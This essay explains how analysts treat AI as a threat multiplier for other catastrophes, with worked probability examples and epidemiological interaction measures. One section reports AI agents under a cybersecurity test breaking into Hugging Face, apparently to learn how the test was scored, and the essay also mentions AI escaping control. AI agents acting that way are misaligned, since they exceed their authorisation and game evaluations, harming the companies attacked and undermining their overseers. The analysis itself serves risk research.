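# AI as a threat multiplier: how risk analysts model compounding shocks, and why the claims are hard to test

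## Where the idea comes from and the vocabulary it needs

A threat multiplier raises the probability or severity of harms that have other causes. American defence analysts introduced the phrase in 2007 to describe climate change. More recently, researchers who study catastrophic risk have similarly argued that artificial intelligence (AI) makes cyberattacks, epidemics, wars or financial crises more likely, more damaging, or more likely to happen together. A person can hold this view without sharing the better-known worry that an AI system might escape human control, and vice versa.

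### A hospital system in a bad winter

The following case and its numbers are invented. A respiratory epidemic reaches a region with ten hospitals. Patients fill about 85 per cent of the beds in an ordinary winter, but all of them by the third week of the epidemic. That week, a criminal group locks the patient records of four of the hospitals and demands a ransom. Doctors there cannot see allergies or scan results, and ambulance crews have nowhere else to take people. The group used an AI system to write its fraudulent emails and adapt its malicious code, which it would once have had to hire specialists to do. The attack cost a fifth of what it would have a few years earlier.

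Disaster researchers analyse a case like this using the terms hazard, exposure and vulnerability. *Hazards with Escalation Potential* (Stauffer, Kirsch-Wood and colleagues, 2023), a briefing note for the United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction, defines a hazard as a process, phenomenon or human activity that may cause death, injury, damage or disruption. The epidemic and the cyberattack are both hazards. Exposure means that people or assets are where a hazard can reach them. The region's population is exposed to the epidemic. The cyberattack can reach whatever the hospitals have connected to a network, and location hardly matters. Vulnerability covers the conditions that make people or systems more susceptible to harm, such as old software, staff who have never practised working on paper, or a lack of spare beds.

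The two hazards interact through spare beds. In an ordinary winter, the four hospitals hit by the cyberattack could have sent patients to the other six. The epidemic filled the spare beds, so it harmed patients directly and also made the region more vulnerable to the cyberattack. A health ministry that keeps separate registers for diseases and computer failures could easily miss this, because the combination fits neither register.

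A shock is a sudden event that disrupts a system's normal operation. The attack is a shock, and so is the surge in admissions, though it takes weeks. In this case AI is a background condition rather than a shock, because it made an attack cheaper long before anyone launched one. Researchers call such a condition a risk factor when it raises the probability of some specified catastrophe, and a security factor when it lowers that probability. A yearly drill in working without computers would be a security factor.

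Baseline risk is the risk that would exist without the AI contribution being assessed. Criminals attacked hospitals before they had AI, so the baseline is not zero. Suppose that without AI they would have paralysed several of the region's hospitals in one winter out of twenty, and that with AI they do so in one out of ten. The baseline is one in twenty, and AI adds another one in twenty. An analyst who attributed the whole one in ten to AI would overstate its effect by a factor of two. In practice nobody can observe both figures, because once criminals have AI, analysts have only old records and estimates of what winters without it would be like.

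The last term is systemic risk, the risk that a whole system fails through the links between its parts. Suppose the four hospitals lost their records together because they had bought software from the same supplier, and the disruption then spread to the other six through the ambulance routes. Each hospital might have judged its own risk correctly and still missed the risk to the whole system. Stauffer and colleagues link the growth of such risks to globalisation since the 1950s, which has tied societies together through flows of information, goods, capital and people. A hazard that interrupts one of these flows can do damage far from where it started.

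### A phrase for generals

In 2006 the CNA Corporation, a nonprofit that researches national security, asked eleven retired American generals and admirals to study how climate change would affect the country's defence. They deliberated for eight months, according to *National Security and the Threat of Climate Change* (2007), the Wilson Center's account of the discussion where they presented their findings. The executive director of this Military Advisory Board was Sherri Goodman, a lawyer who had been responsible for environmental security at the Pentagon from 1993 to 2001.

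Most of the officers Goodman had to persuade had never thought much about the climate, and some doubted that human industry was warming it, according to BuzzFeed News' *Meet The Woman Whose Two-Word Catchphrase Made the Military Care About Climate*. So she adapted a piece of Pentagon jargon, "force multiplier", which officers in the 1990s had used for everything from laser-guided bombs to positioning satellites. A positioning satellite destroys nothing, but it lets the same aircraft achieve more with the same bombs. Goodman applied the idea to dangers. In a later interview with the Wilson Center, she said she had wanted a term that would resonate with defence professionals and also reach a wider public.

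The board's report, which CNA (2007) published that April, called climate change "a threat multiplier for instability in some of the most volatile regions". The board reasoned that food production would fall, clean water would become scarcer, disease would spread and people would move in search of resources. Under these pressures, some governments that already have a thin margin for survival would weaken or fail, leaving room for internal conflict and extremism to grow. The board was concerned with the timing of these problems as well as their severity, a point that people who quote the phrase tend to leave out. A conventional threat involves a single adversary who acts at a particular time and place, whereas climate change could produce several chronic conditions around the world in the same period.

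The wording also let the board avoid settling who or what was warming the planet, or claiming that warming alone would start any particular war. In their opening letter, the officers wrote of "moving beyond the arguments of cause and effect" and getting on with planning. Marc Levy, a political scientist at Columbia University, told BuzzFeed News that the board was presenting climate change as responsible for multiple threats, not as the driver of everything. The board expected climate change to multiply other threats and also to cause direct harm, from larger-scale natural disasters to flooding at low-lying military bases.

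This was a sensible way to talk to planners. General Gordon Sullivan, the board's chairman, argued in the CNA report that commanders never have complete certainty and that waiting for it gets people hurt. But a claim framed to justify acting before the evidence is in is usually hard to check afterwards, and the board's central finding didn't put a number on the multiplier.

The modesty of the phrase has also proved hard to keep up. At the launch in 2007 General Charles Wald described a chain of events in Darfur: prolonged drought cost farmers their arable land, they moved into areas that herders traditionally used, and fighting followed, which by then continued for partly different reasons. The BuzzFeed News article has drought simply sparking the war. Goodman herself, in an interview for The Diplomat's *Threat Multiplier* (2024), said that climate change had "directed China towards Africa"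 in search of fish. In the shorter versions the other causes have dropped out, and they were what the word "multiplier" was there to preserve. (Whether climate affects conflict at all, and how strongly, has since become a research field of its own.)

*Climate Change as a “Threat Multiplier”*, Goodman and Baudu's history of the concept, defines the term to mean that the effects of climate change interact with existing threats and other drivers of instability, and can make them worse. The definition still makes sense with "AI" in place of "climate change", and people later extended the concept to AI in more or less this way.

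### The same claim about AI

*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) sets out one of the more careful early versions of the idea, using two definitions from the philosopher Toby Ord. An existential risk threatens to destroy humanity's long-term potential, whether through extinction, a collapse with no recovery, or permanent tyranny. An existential risk factor may not be such a risk itself, but it makes an existential catastrophe more likely or leaves people less able to respond to one. The usual example is a war between great powers, which might not end civilisation but could push governments towards nuclear or biological weapons that would.

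They hypothesised that AI systems already in use, or clearly on the way, act as risk factors of this kind. They wrote before ChatGPT's release, and much of the AI they had in mind ranks search results, recommends posts or recognises faces. They traced its influence through power relations (between states, between states and corporations, and between states and citizens) and through information (social media and cybersecurity). In their pandemic example, recommendation systems that reward engagement help false claims spread. People who believe the claims lose trust in public institutions, and fewer of them accept quarantine or vaccination, so a disease that AI did not create kills more people. They also described a more direct path, in which AI helps a malicious person design a pathogen, but admitted that this was speculative.

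Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen drew all of these paths as a diagram, with AI on the left, existential risks on the right and causal arrows between them. They put no numbers on the arrows, but they did try a rough ranking by counting connections. Relations between states ranked highest, because tension there affects five of the six sources of risk they considered. They called any such comparison "speculative at best". That caution is justified, because the count depends on how finely someone divides the diagram into boxes, and one strong link may matter more than five weak ones. They also largely set aside the benefits of AI and did not estimate a net effect, so the paper establishes that plausible paths exist but not whether AI raises existential risk on balance.

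They did not consider cybersecurity a primary risk factor for any of their catastrophes. In their account, it contributes only by affecting relations between states, for instance by shifting the balance between attack and defence, so their diagram has no arrow from cyberattacks to pandemics. In the hospital case, a locked records system is a disaster for the region but falls far short of ending humanity's potential, and a risk factor for a regional disaster need not be a risk factor for an existential one.

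A year later, climate change and AI appeared together in a study by Stauffer and colleagues, including a co-author from the International Science Council. They investigated which hazards could escalate into a global catastrophe, using the common but arbitrary threshold of a tenth of the world's population dead. They started with an official list of 302 hazards and surveyed experts, using 254 of the responses. The ten highest-ranked hazards included deadly pandemics, infrastructure disruption and international armed conflict. Climate change and AI weren't on the official list, but respondents raised both, and Stauffer and colleagues described them as processes that could "create, modify or amplify" other hazards, vulnerabilities and exposures.

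They described several ways AI could do this. Automated decision-making could worsen a dispute between states or fail to detect a new outbreak, and misuse of AI in biotechnology could produce deadlier pathogens. Besides treating AI as a threat multiplier, they wrote that it poses an existential risk in its own right.

The survey records expert opinion, with few responses for any single hazard. The unanimous verdict on international armed conflict came from 26 people. Respondents split 38 to 39 on flash floods, and the authors kept any hazard with at least five responses. AI was not on the list, so respondents never scored it as they did floods and wars. The survey does show that disaster risk specialists, most of whom presumably do not work on AI, had begun to think of it as something that alters the hazards they study.

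By 2026 the idea had become a premise for policy advice. The summary of the Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) opens by stating that AI "is no longer a standalone technology policy issue". "Standalone" here refers to how governments divide up their work. The federation had spent 18 months on the subject with the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies. The federation's analysts argued that AI risk arises from the interaction between capable tools and the institutions that use them, and that AI may affect threat, vulnerability and consequence all at once. They also considered the possibility that increasingly autonomous systems could escape human control and become threats themselves.

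The summary uses "may" often, but the language around it was less guarded. In the press release from the Federation of American Scientists (2026), Anthony Aguirre, the head of the Future of Life Institute, called AI "a force multiplier" across nuclear, biological, cyber and military systems, using the jargon that Goodman's phrase came from. In a later post, the Federation said AI had already "supercharged" the threat of nuclear weapons, but offered no measurement. The claim became more certain as people repeated it, as did the claim about drought and Darfur.

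### Systemic risk in European law

"Systemic risk" has a second, much narrower sense in AI policy. In the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, it is a legal category for general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and be built into other companies' products. The Act defines it as a risk specific to these models' "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must also have a significant impact on the European market, either through the models' reach or through actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and it must be able to spread at scale along the chain of companies and users that rely on the models. As adopted, the Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetical operations. The developer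 then has extra duties, including testing the model and reporting serious incidents.

A risk can be systemic in one sense but not the other. If a faulty update from the hospitals' software supplier had taken down all ten record systems without any AI involved, the failure would have been systemic in the general sense but not the legal one. A highly capable model that could coach a lone attacker through making a pathogen might fall within the legal category even though the harm would not require a network of institutions to fail. The criminals in the invented case might have used a small, freely available model that the legal category does not cover. Claims about AI and compounding crises nearly always rely on the general sense.

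### What does AI multiply, by how much, and how would anyone know?

The officers wrote in 2007 about instability, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen about the probability of existential catastrophe, and Stauffer and colleagues about hazards, exposures and vulnerabilities. These are different quantities, so an estimate of one cannot confirm or refute a claim about another. Even in the hospital case, AI could multiply the threat in different ways. It might make attacks more frequent or let each attack reach more hospitals. It might also help criminals time their attacks for weeks when wards are full and managers are most willing to pay, which would increase the harm without increasing the number of attacks.

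AI would be a multiplier whether it multiplied a risk by 1.05 or by 20, but the two would call for very different responses. The factor could also be below one, if hospitals gain more from AI in defence than criminals gain in attack. Even a large factor means little without the baseline risk, since doubling a one-in-a-million chance leaves it very small.

The hardest of the three questions is whether anyone could find out. After the hypothetical winter, investigators could establish that the beds were full, that the criminals had locked the records and that they had used AI to do it, but not whether the attack would have happened without AI.

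## The difference between a threat multiplier and a standalone hazard

A standalone hazard can cause the harm in question with no other hazard present. Standalone hazards and threat multipliers both make harm more likely, so a definition that mentions only probability can't distinguish them. To call AI a threat multiplier in the hospital case, an analyst needs to know how likely the attack would have been without AI, and also whether AI could have done the damage without the criminals. If it could have, AI would be a standalone hazard.

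### Ord's button

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen took their definition of an existential risk factor from Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020). In an 80,000 Hours interview, *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*, Ord explained how he measures the size of such a factor. He imagined a button that would guarantee no war between great powers for the next hundred years. The size of great-power war as a risk factor is the amount by which pressing the button would reduce total existential risk. Ord put the total at one in six for the century and guessed that the button would remove about a tenth of it, which is about one in sixty, or somewhat more than a percentage point. He put the risk from asteroids far below one per cent, so on his figures great-power war contributes more existential risk than asteroids do, even if no such war would itself end humanity's prospects.

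Both of Ord's inputs are personal judgements. His method is more useful than his numbers because it puts direct risks and risk factors on the same scale. Oddly, as Ord accepts, the sizes do not have to add up to the total risk. Suppose, for illustration, that half the danger from engineered pathogens comes from weapons programmes that only great-power rivalry keeps going. The sizes assigned to the rivalry and to the pathogens would both include that half, so eliminating both would reduce the risk by less than the two sizes combined.

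Ord called the concept dangerous because almost everything people already care about bears on existential risk a little. He worried that they would use the concept to justify whatever they had wanted to work on anyway. The same concern applies to AI, which people use in so many activities that it is probably a risk factor for most catastrophes and a security factor for many of them too. The button is also harder to describe for AI than for war. If it abolished all AI, the criminals would lose their tools, but the hospitals would also lose any AI they used to detect intruders. If it only stopped criminals from using AI to write malicious code, analysts would be asking a different and usually more practical question.

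### Why probability alone cannot separate them

A contributor to *On the difference between x-risks and x-risk factors*, an online discussion ("x-risk" is short for existential risk), doubted that there was much of a difference to define. Let X be a catastrophe and Y a risk factor for it. Then X is more likely given Y than it is in general:

Pr(X | Y) > Pr(X)

Multiplying both sides by Pr(Y) gives

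Pr(X and Y) > Pr(X) × Pr(Y)

and dividing by Pr(X) gives

Pr(Y | X) > Pr(Y).

If a risk factor raises the probability of a catastrophe, then the catastrophe also raises the probability of the risk factor. Each therefore counts as a risk factor for the other if probability is the only test.

The invented hospital figures show that this relation has little to do with causation. Suppose that the criminals have AI in 100 of 200 winters, and that they paralyse the hospitals in 10 of the winters with AI and 5 of the winters without it. An attack happens in 7.5 per cent of all winters and in 10 per cent of winters with AI, which is a third more. The criminals have AI in 50 per cent of all winters and in 67 per cent of winters with an attack (10 of 15), which is also a third more, although attacking hospitals does not give them AI.

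A second problem is that Y can raise the probability of X without contributing to it. Perhaps the best-funded gangs adopt AI first and would have succeeded anyway. An analyst who learns that a gang uses AI may then have good reason to expect more attacks from that gang, even if the AI makes no difference. Looking back on *The Precipice*, Ord drew a similar distinction for climate change. He argued that efforts to cut emissions lowered the risk, whereas evidence that temperatures respond less to emissions than people had feared only showed that the risk had been lower all along.

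A commenter in the same online discussion argued that the trouble lay in causality rather than in existential risk. Newton's second law equates force with mass times acceleration, and the equals sign has no direction, yet everyone agrees that pushing a sofa makes it move and not the reverse. Drawing on Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who works on causal reasoning, the commenter said that causality comes from the difference between what someone manipulates and what changes as a result. The commenter also suggested that a "factor" is relative to the problem someone is working on, so a specialist in pandemics treats war as an outside factor, while a specialist in war does the opposite. That seems right about how people use the word, but a specialist's field has no bearing on whether preventing a war would also make a pandemic less likely.

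### A causal test

The definition therefore has to describe what would happen if AI's role changed and everything else stayed the same. AI multiplies a threat if the harm would be less likely or less severe with AI in a smaller role, and if the harm also depends on some other hazard. To find out whether AI is a standalone hazard, the analyst instead removes the other hazard and leaves AI in place.

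The table shows both tests applied to the hospitals. Its numbers are all invented, and each is the chance of a paralysing attack in one winter.

| AI's role | Criminals active | No criminals |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 20 | 0 |
| A tool for criminals | 1 in 10 | 0 |
| A tool for criminals, and also agents that sometimes attack unprompted | about 1 in 8 | 1 in 40 |

In the second row, AI doubles the risk, but only where there are criminals to use it. The third row adds AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision), and the risk is no longer zero when there are no criminals. The left-hand column alone shows the risk rising at each step, but not that the last step adds a risk that remains without criminals.

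"Left the rest alone" means holding fixed only what AI's role does not affect, such as the age of the hospitals' software or the number of people inclined to extortion. The analyst should not hold the cost of an attack fixed, because AI had its effect by lowering that cost. The analyst should also allow for the possibility that, without AI, the criminals might hire specialists, as they once did.

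The test also settles a puzzle from the online discussion, because it shows that the order of two disasters does not determine which is the risk and which is the risk factor. People usually think of pandemics as risks and wars as risk factors. Suppose a pandemic devastates humanity, and a war then causes the permanent collapse of civilisation. The war does not become the risk, and the pandemic the factor, just because the war came last. If civilisation would have survived either disaster alone, neither was a standalone cause of the collapse, and each made the other worse.

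### Four roles for AI in a nuclear crisis

AI can contribute to a harm in at least four ways, and nuclear war is a useful example because it plainly has other causes. *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk* (Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke, 2023) outlines six hypothetical scenarios in which AI used in, around or against nuclear weapons makes escalation more likely. The paper does not sort the scenarios by causal role, but it contains an example of each of the four ways.

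AI can itself trigger the harm. If a state allowed an AI system to authorise nuclear launches, a false alarm in that system could start a war that no leader had chosen. Few states seem interested in going that far, but the Soviet Union built a similar system, called Perimeter, which it could switch on during a crisis. If the sensors then detected signs of a nuclear attack and the system lost contact with the Kremlin, it would launch the arsenal more or less automatically, with a few human operators still involved.

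AI can also modify the effect of another cause. States keep nuclear weapons on submarines so that they can retaliate after a first strike, and cheap autonomous drones might be able to track those submarines. The drones wouldn't cause a territorial dispute between two states, but a government that believed it could find and destroy its rival's submarines would have more reason to strike first, so the dispute would be more likely to end in nuclear war.

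In other cases, AI is an intermediate step between another cause and the harm. A military race may push states to deploy AI before they have made it safe, and one of these systems may then fail in a way that leads to escalation. A ban on premature deployment would prevent war by this route, but the rivalry could still lead to war in other ways.

Finally, AI can be a common cause of several harms. Maas and colleagues worried that AI-generated disinformation would make it harder for societies to agree on what is true and to act together on a nuclear crisis or another global threat. A nuclear crisis and an epidemic might then both go badly in the same year without either affecting the other. An observer who overlooked the disinformation could easily conclude that one had made the other worse.

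A single system can have more than one of these roles, and none of them depends on how advanced the AI is. The roles matter because each involves a different thing that someone could change.

### A person who could not have made the weapon without AI

Suppose someone wants to make a biological weapon, lacks the skill, and succeeds only because an AI system supplies it. "Enabler" describes the AI's role better than "multiplier", because the risk from this person was zero without the AI, and multiplying zero by any number still gives zero. The AI isn't a standalone hazard either, since it would have made no weapon without the person. It was one step in carrying out the person's intention, necessary for the harm but not sufficient.

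"Multiplier" fits again for the whole group of people who might try. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 people in the world can make such a weapon, that AI raises this to 10,000, and that one capable person in 100,000 attempts it each year. Expected attempts then rise from one every thousand years to one every ten, a factor of 100, although the factor is undefined for nearly everyone in the larger group because they could not make the weapon before.

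This calculation assumes that newcomers are as unlikely to attempt it as the experts were, and that assumption is its weak point. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Ord observed that the reassuring historical record covers only the few people who have ever had the means, and that we can learn very little from it about what would happen if a hundred times as many had them. His interviewer, Robert Wiblin, added that the process of becoming a professor may filter out unstable people. If AI lets people skip that process, the true factor could be well above 100, though it could also be below 100 if the work still takes resources or patience that most newcomers lack.

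### A decision aid that shortens the time to think

Maas and colleagues considered AI in nuclear command and control, which they defined as the warning, communication and weapon systems used to order or prevent a nuclear strike, and the people who run them. AI in these systems could speed up a conflict and leave leaders less time to decide. They linked this to two kinds of unintended escalation. In inadvertent escalation, leaders use weapons based on wrong information. In accidental escalation, a mixture of human, machine and organisational failures leads to a launch without any properly informed decision.

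The term "multiplier" fits the AI decision aid well because the weapons and the crisis both exist for other reasons. Cutting the time for a decision from thirty minutes to ten does no damage when there is nothing to decide. Without the aid, leaders would still face the crisis, but they would have more time to discover that a warning is false.

The distinction is less clear if the same aid generates the false warning. If the two states had no dispute at the time, AI would have started the crisis. An analyst who treats nuclear arsenals as part of the background will call this a standalone hazard, while one who counts the arsenals as a hazard will call it a multiplier. They disagree only about the term, since both expect the danger to disappear if either the aid or the arsenals are removed. The second analyst's label fits the definition used here better, because a false missile warning would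 kill nobody if there were no missiles.

AI could also multiply a threat without having the abilities governments believe it has. Maas and colleagues pointed out that a state's beliefs about an adversary's AI can create pressure to act quickly even if nobody has deployed the system. "AI multiplies the threat" then refers to what governments think AI can do. Reducing the threat would mean changing those beliefs, perhaps through inspections or talks, because switching off a machine would achieve nothing.

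The direction of the effect is also uncertain. An aid that sorted warning data faster could restore some of the time leaders have lost to fast weapons, which would make it a security factor. Because there has never been an all-out nuclear war, researchers can study this only indirectly, for instance through simulated crises.

### When the AI is the intruder

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while OpenAI was putting them through a cybersecurity test. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. Its investigators thought the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's scoring worked.

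This break-in was a standalone hazard because there was no criminal group whose reach the AI extended. OpenAI's staff designed the test and failed to contain it, and weaknesses in Hugging Face's systems let the agents in. But failed controls and weak defences are vulnerabilities, which a standalone hazard may need in order to cause harm. A flood is still a hazard when it gets through a badly built dyke. This event therefore belongs in the table's column without criminals.

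Computer break-ins have had other causes for decades, so AI only made that class of harm more common. In this incident, though, AI added a new source of break-ins instead of making an existing source more productive, so arresting every criminal hacker in the world would not have prevented it.

Two months earlier, analysts at the Federation of American Scientists had warned that highly autonomous AI may blur the boundary between threat and vulnerability, because a weakness in the oversight of a system could result in the system itself becoming a threat. The Hugging Face break-in looks like a small case of this. It was serious for the companies involved, but an AI system's ability to break into a company without a human attacker is not evidence that it could cause a global catastrophe on its own.

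### One technology on several paths

Whether a weapon counts as a standalone hazard can depend on how large a harm the analyst has in mind. Maas and colleagues asked whether lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human operator, could by themselves cause a global catastrophe, with a threshold of a million deaths across several regions within a few years. They cited Anthony Aguirre's estimate that an attack causing 100,000 casualties with swarms of small armed drones might cost $40 million. The estimate assumes that each drone costs $100, half of them fail, and delivery costs as much as the drones. A single American B61 nuclear bomb costs about $4.9 million, so the drones did not look cost-effective for a state with other options.

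Supply seemed a tighter limit. A 2019 forecast put military purchases of attack drones worldwide at about 2,000 over the following decade, while consumers bought around five million drones in 2020. Maas and colleagues concluded that swarms were unlikely to reach their threshold in the near term, but they allowed that determined states could expand production quickly, so this conclusion could soon be out of date. They also accepted that a swarm might be as destructive as the Hiroshima bomb. A swarm could therefore be a standalone hazard to a city but not to the world, while drones that shadow nuclear submarines would endanger the world by making the use of nuclear weapons more likely.

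Ord similarly distinguishes between climate change's direct risk and its effect on other risks. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he put the chance that it would directly cause an existential catastrophe this century at about one in a thousand, mostly to allow for mechanisms that nobody has thought of. He guessed that it adds between 0.1 and 1 percentage points as a risk factor, by straining governments and cooperation between them. He also suggested that this strain might raise the largest risks, including AI, by a tenth, which would make climate change a multiplier of the threat from AI.

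"Threat multiplier" describes a path from a cause to a particular harm, and AI lies on many such paths. Whether a catastrophe would come in one blow (decisive) or build up from smaller harms (accumulative) is a separate question. The label matters in practice because it affects who can reduce the risk. If AI only multiplies the danger of nuclear war, diplomats can shrink its contribution by reducing the arsenals, without changing the AI. Diplomats had no such option in the Hugging Face case, where it was up to the people running the test and those defending the network to reduce the risk.

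## Adding and multiplying: what it means for two risks to interact

Two factors interact when their joint effect differs from what their separate effects predict. That prediction depends on how analysts combine the separate effects. They usually add or multiply them, and the two methods often give different results. Epidemiologists have argued about which to use since the 1970s, mostly in research on cancer, and their results also apply to AI.

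The probabilities in this table are invented. Each is the chance of a global catastrophe within ten years.

| | No acute international tension | Acute international tension |
|---|---|---|
| No widespread AI | 1% | 5% |
| Widespread AI | 2% | 8% |

### Two predictions from the same numbers

The baseline risk is 1 per cent. AI alone adds one percentage point and tension alone adds four, so the joint risk would be 6 per cent if the two effects were additive. In the table, the joint risk is 8 per cent.

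To multiply risks, an analyst uses risk ratios. A risk ratio is the risk with a factor divided by the risk without it. AI alone doubles the baseline risk of 1 per cent, and tension alone multiplies it by five. Multiplying the two ratios gives a predicted joint risk of 10 per cent. The joint risk of 8 per cent is two points below that prediction and two points above the additive prediction of 6 per cent.

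These numbers support opposite headlines. Tension adds four points to the risk in a world without AI and six in a world with it, so AI amplifies the effect of tension. But tension multiplies the risk by five without AI and only by four with it, so AI dampens the effect of tension. Both statements are correct. (The second doesn't mean that AI makes anyone safer, since AI raises the risk in both columns.)

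People who call AI a "multiplier" have partly chosen the multiplicative scale, probably without meaning to. If AI doubled the danger in every circumstance, the joint risk would be 10 per cent and there would be no interaction on that scale. In the table, AI doubles the risk in calm times but multiplies it by only 1.6 in tense ones, so the ratio is smaller where AI adds more risk.

Real data can behave in the same way. In *A Tutorial on Interaction*, VanderWeele and Knol (2014) used figures from 1986 on smoking, asbestos and lung cancer. The risk of lung cancer was 0.11 per cent with neither exposure, 0.67 per cent with asbestos alone, 0.95 per cent with smoking alone and 4.5 per cent with both. The combined risk is higher than the 1.5 per cent or so predicted by adding the separate effects, but lower than the 5.8 per cent or so predicted by multiplying the ratios.

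A little algebra shows why the scales disagree. Write p₀₀ for the risk with neither factor, p₁₀ for AI alone, p₀₁ for tension alone and p₁₁ for both. Adding predicts p₁₀ + p₀₁ − p₀₀, and multiplying predicts p₁₀ × p₀₁ / p₀₀. The second prediction exceeds the first by

(p₁₀ − p₀₀) × (p₀₁ − p₀₀) / p₀₀

which in the table is 1 × 4 / 1, or four points. This gap is zero only if one of the factors has no effect by itself. Two factors that each have an effect must therefore interact on at least one of the two scales. VanderWeele and Knol concluded that reporting an interaction on some unspecified scale amounts to acknowledging that both factors do something. "AI interacts with international tension" is a similarly weak claim unless its author names the scale.

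Some interactions appear whether an analyst compares risks using differences or ratios. Suppose an AI warning system made war less likely in calm times, by catching false alarms, and more likely in a crisis, by hurrying leaders. Its effect would change direction on either scale. VanderWeele and Knol described a breast cancer trial with this pattern, in which patients under 50 with low levels of progesterone receptors did better without tamoxifen and everyone else did better with it. An interaction also appears on both scales when a factor has an effect in one setting but none in another, as in the invented hospital case, where AI as a criminals' tool did nothing without criminals. Claims of either kind are stronger than claims about amplification because they don't depend on the choice of scale.

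### How much harm an intervention would avert

Epidemiologists often know risk ratios but not the risks behind them. To find out whether a joint effect is more than additive, they can use a measure that VanderWeele and Knol credit to the epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman, the relative excess risk due to interaction (RERI):

RERI = RR₁₁ − RR₁₀ − RR₀₁ + 1

Here RR₁₁ is the risk ratio for both factors together, and RR₁₀ and RR₀₁ are the ratios for each alone, all relative to the risk with neither. In the table, RERI is 8 − 2 − 5 + 1 = 2. A positive value means the joint effect is more than additive, and a negative value means it is less than additive.

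The size of RERI is harder to interpret than its sign, because RERI is the additive excess divided by the baseline risk. Suppose a second analyst thinks the baseline is 0.5 per cent but agrees about how many percentage points each factor adds, alone and together. Her four risks are 0.5, 1.5, 4.5 and 7.5 per cent. The excess is still two points, but RERI is now 15 − 3 − 9 + 1 = 4. Epidemiologists can usually measure the baseline, but for a global catastrophe it is a guess, so two people could report very different values of RERI even if they agree about how many points of risk a policy could remove.

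The additive scale matters because the number of harms an intervention prevents depends on the difference between risks. Removing AI's contribution would avert one catastrophe in every hundred calm decades and three in every hundred tense ones. Someone who compared only the ratios, 2 and 1.6, would wrongly prioritize calm decades. The same mistake is possible with the asbestos figures. Asbestos multiplies the risk by about 6.1 for non-smokers and 4.7 for smokers, but eliminating exposure would prevent about 6 cancers per thousand non-smokers and 36 per thousand smokers.

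A constant ratio can be just as misleading. Oral contraceptives raise the risk of blood clots in the veins, and so does an inherited mutation called factor V Leiden. VanderWeele and Knol cited a study that found almost no multiplicative interaction between the two, meaning that the pill multiplied the risk by a similar amount in women with and without the mutation. But women with the mutation started from roughly seven times the risk, so the pill gave them a far larger absolute increase. A doctor who took "no interaction" to mean that the mutation didn't matter when prescribing the pill would have made a dangerous mistake. A threat multiplier in the literal sense works the same way, adding the most risk where the baseline is already high.

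There is also a case for using ratios, which may carry over better from one setting to another. VanderWeele and Knol cited a comparison of 125 meta-analyses (studies that pool earlier trials). Effects varied detectably between trials in 47 per cent of cases when researchers used risk differences, and in 35 per cent when they used odds ratios, which are closely related to risk ratios. VanderWeele and Knol were unsure whether this reflected the treatments or just the power of the statistical tests. If ratios really are more stable, an analyst who learns that AI doubles the frequency of some attack in one country can reasonably start by assuming that it does the same in another, but still needs the second country's baseline to work out the harm.

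Researchers also tend to report the multiplicative measure because standard software produces it automatically. VanderWeele and Knol cited a review of 75 studies from leading epidemiology journals, in which well over half had assessed interaction in some form but only one reported an additive measure. Thompson and Zhao (2020), in *Choosing Statistical Models to Assess Biological Interaction as a Departure from Additivity*, quoted a 2007 reporting guideline as describing a consensus that the additive scale is more appropriate for public health and clinical decisions. VanderWeele and Knol recommended reporting both scales. Someone deciding where to spend money on reducing risk should usually base the decision on the additive one.

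### What the excess reveals about causes

Two factors can have a more than additive joint effect even if neither changes how the other works. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a catastrophe requires a crisis to break out and then to escalate. Without AI or tension, a crisis breaks out in 10 per cent of decades and 10 per cent of crises escalate, so the risk of catastrophe is 1 per cent per decade. Tension raises only the chance of a crisis, to 50 per cent, and AI raises only the chance that a crisis escalates, to 20 per cent. The risk is then 2 per cent with AI alone, 5 per cent with tension alone and 10 per cent with both, which gives a RERI of 4.

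The excess arises only because the catastrophe needs both steps. VanderWeele and Knol gave an example with the same structure, based on two-stage theories of cancer. Models that multiply threat, vulnerability and consequence have this structure built in. The result would be 8 per cent rather than 10 only if something else changed. For example, commanders might trust AI less when tension is high, so that only 16 per cent of crises escalate. But many other mechanisms could also produce 8 per cent, and *Strengthening the Reporting of Observational Studies in Epidemiology (STROBE)*, the guideline that Thompson and Zhao quoted, warns that neither an additive nor a multiplicative model points to a particular biological mechanism.

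The numbers do support a more limited inference. Of 100 hypothetical decades with both AI and tension, 8 end in catastrophe. With AI alone, 2 of the 100 would have ended that way, and with tension alone, 5 would have. So at most 7 of the 8 catastrophes would have happened with only one of the factors, and at least one needed both. If neither factor ever prevents a catastrophe, the one that would have happened with neither factor is counted in both the 2 and the 5. Then at most 6 would have happened with only one factor, and at least two needed both. VanderWeele and Knol called this extra assumption a strong one. It is plausible that smoking never prevents lung cancer, but much less plausible that AI never prevents a catastrophe.

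Finding no excess is even weaker evidence. Pearce and Greenland (2022), in *On causal and preventive interdependence*, imagined a group of two people. Either of two exposures makes the first person ill, but the second falls ill only after both. Each exposure alone makes half the group ill and the two together make everyone ill, so the effects add exactly, even though the second person needed both exposures to fall ill. An analyst who found that the effects of AI and tension add in the same way could not rule out that some catastrophes would need both.

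### Shares that come to more than 100 per cent

In the tense world with AI, the risk is 8 per cent. Removing AI would lower it to 5 per cent, which averts 37.5 per cent of the risk. Removing the tension instead would lower it to 2 per cent, which averts 75 per cent of the risk. The two shares add up to 112.5 per cent.

The two shares add up to more than 100% because some catastrophes count towards both. On the simplest reading of the table, one of the 8 catastrophes would happen anyway, AI alone would cause one, tension alone would cause four, and two need both. Removing AI would therefore prevent three catastrophes, the one it would cause alone and the two that need both factors. Removing tension would prevent six, its own four and the same two. Removing both factors would prevent seven, not nine. The sizes of Ord's risk factors can fail to add up for the same reason.

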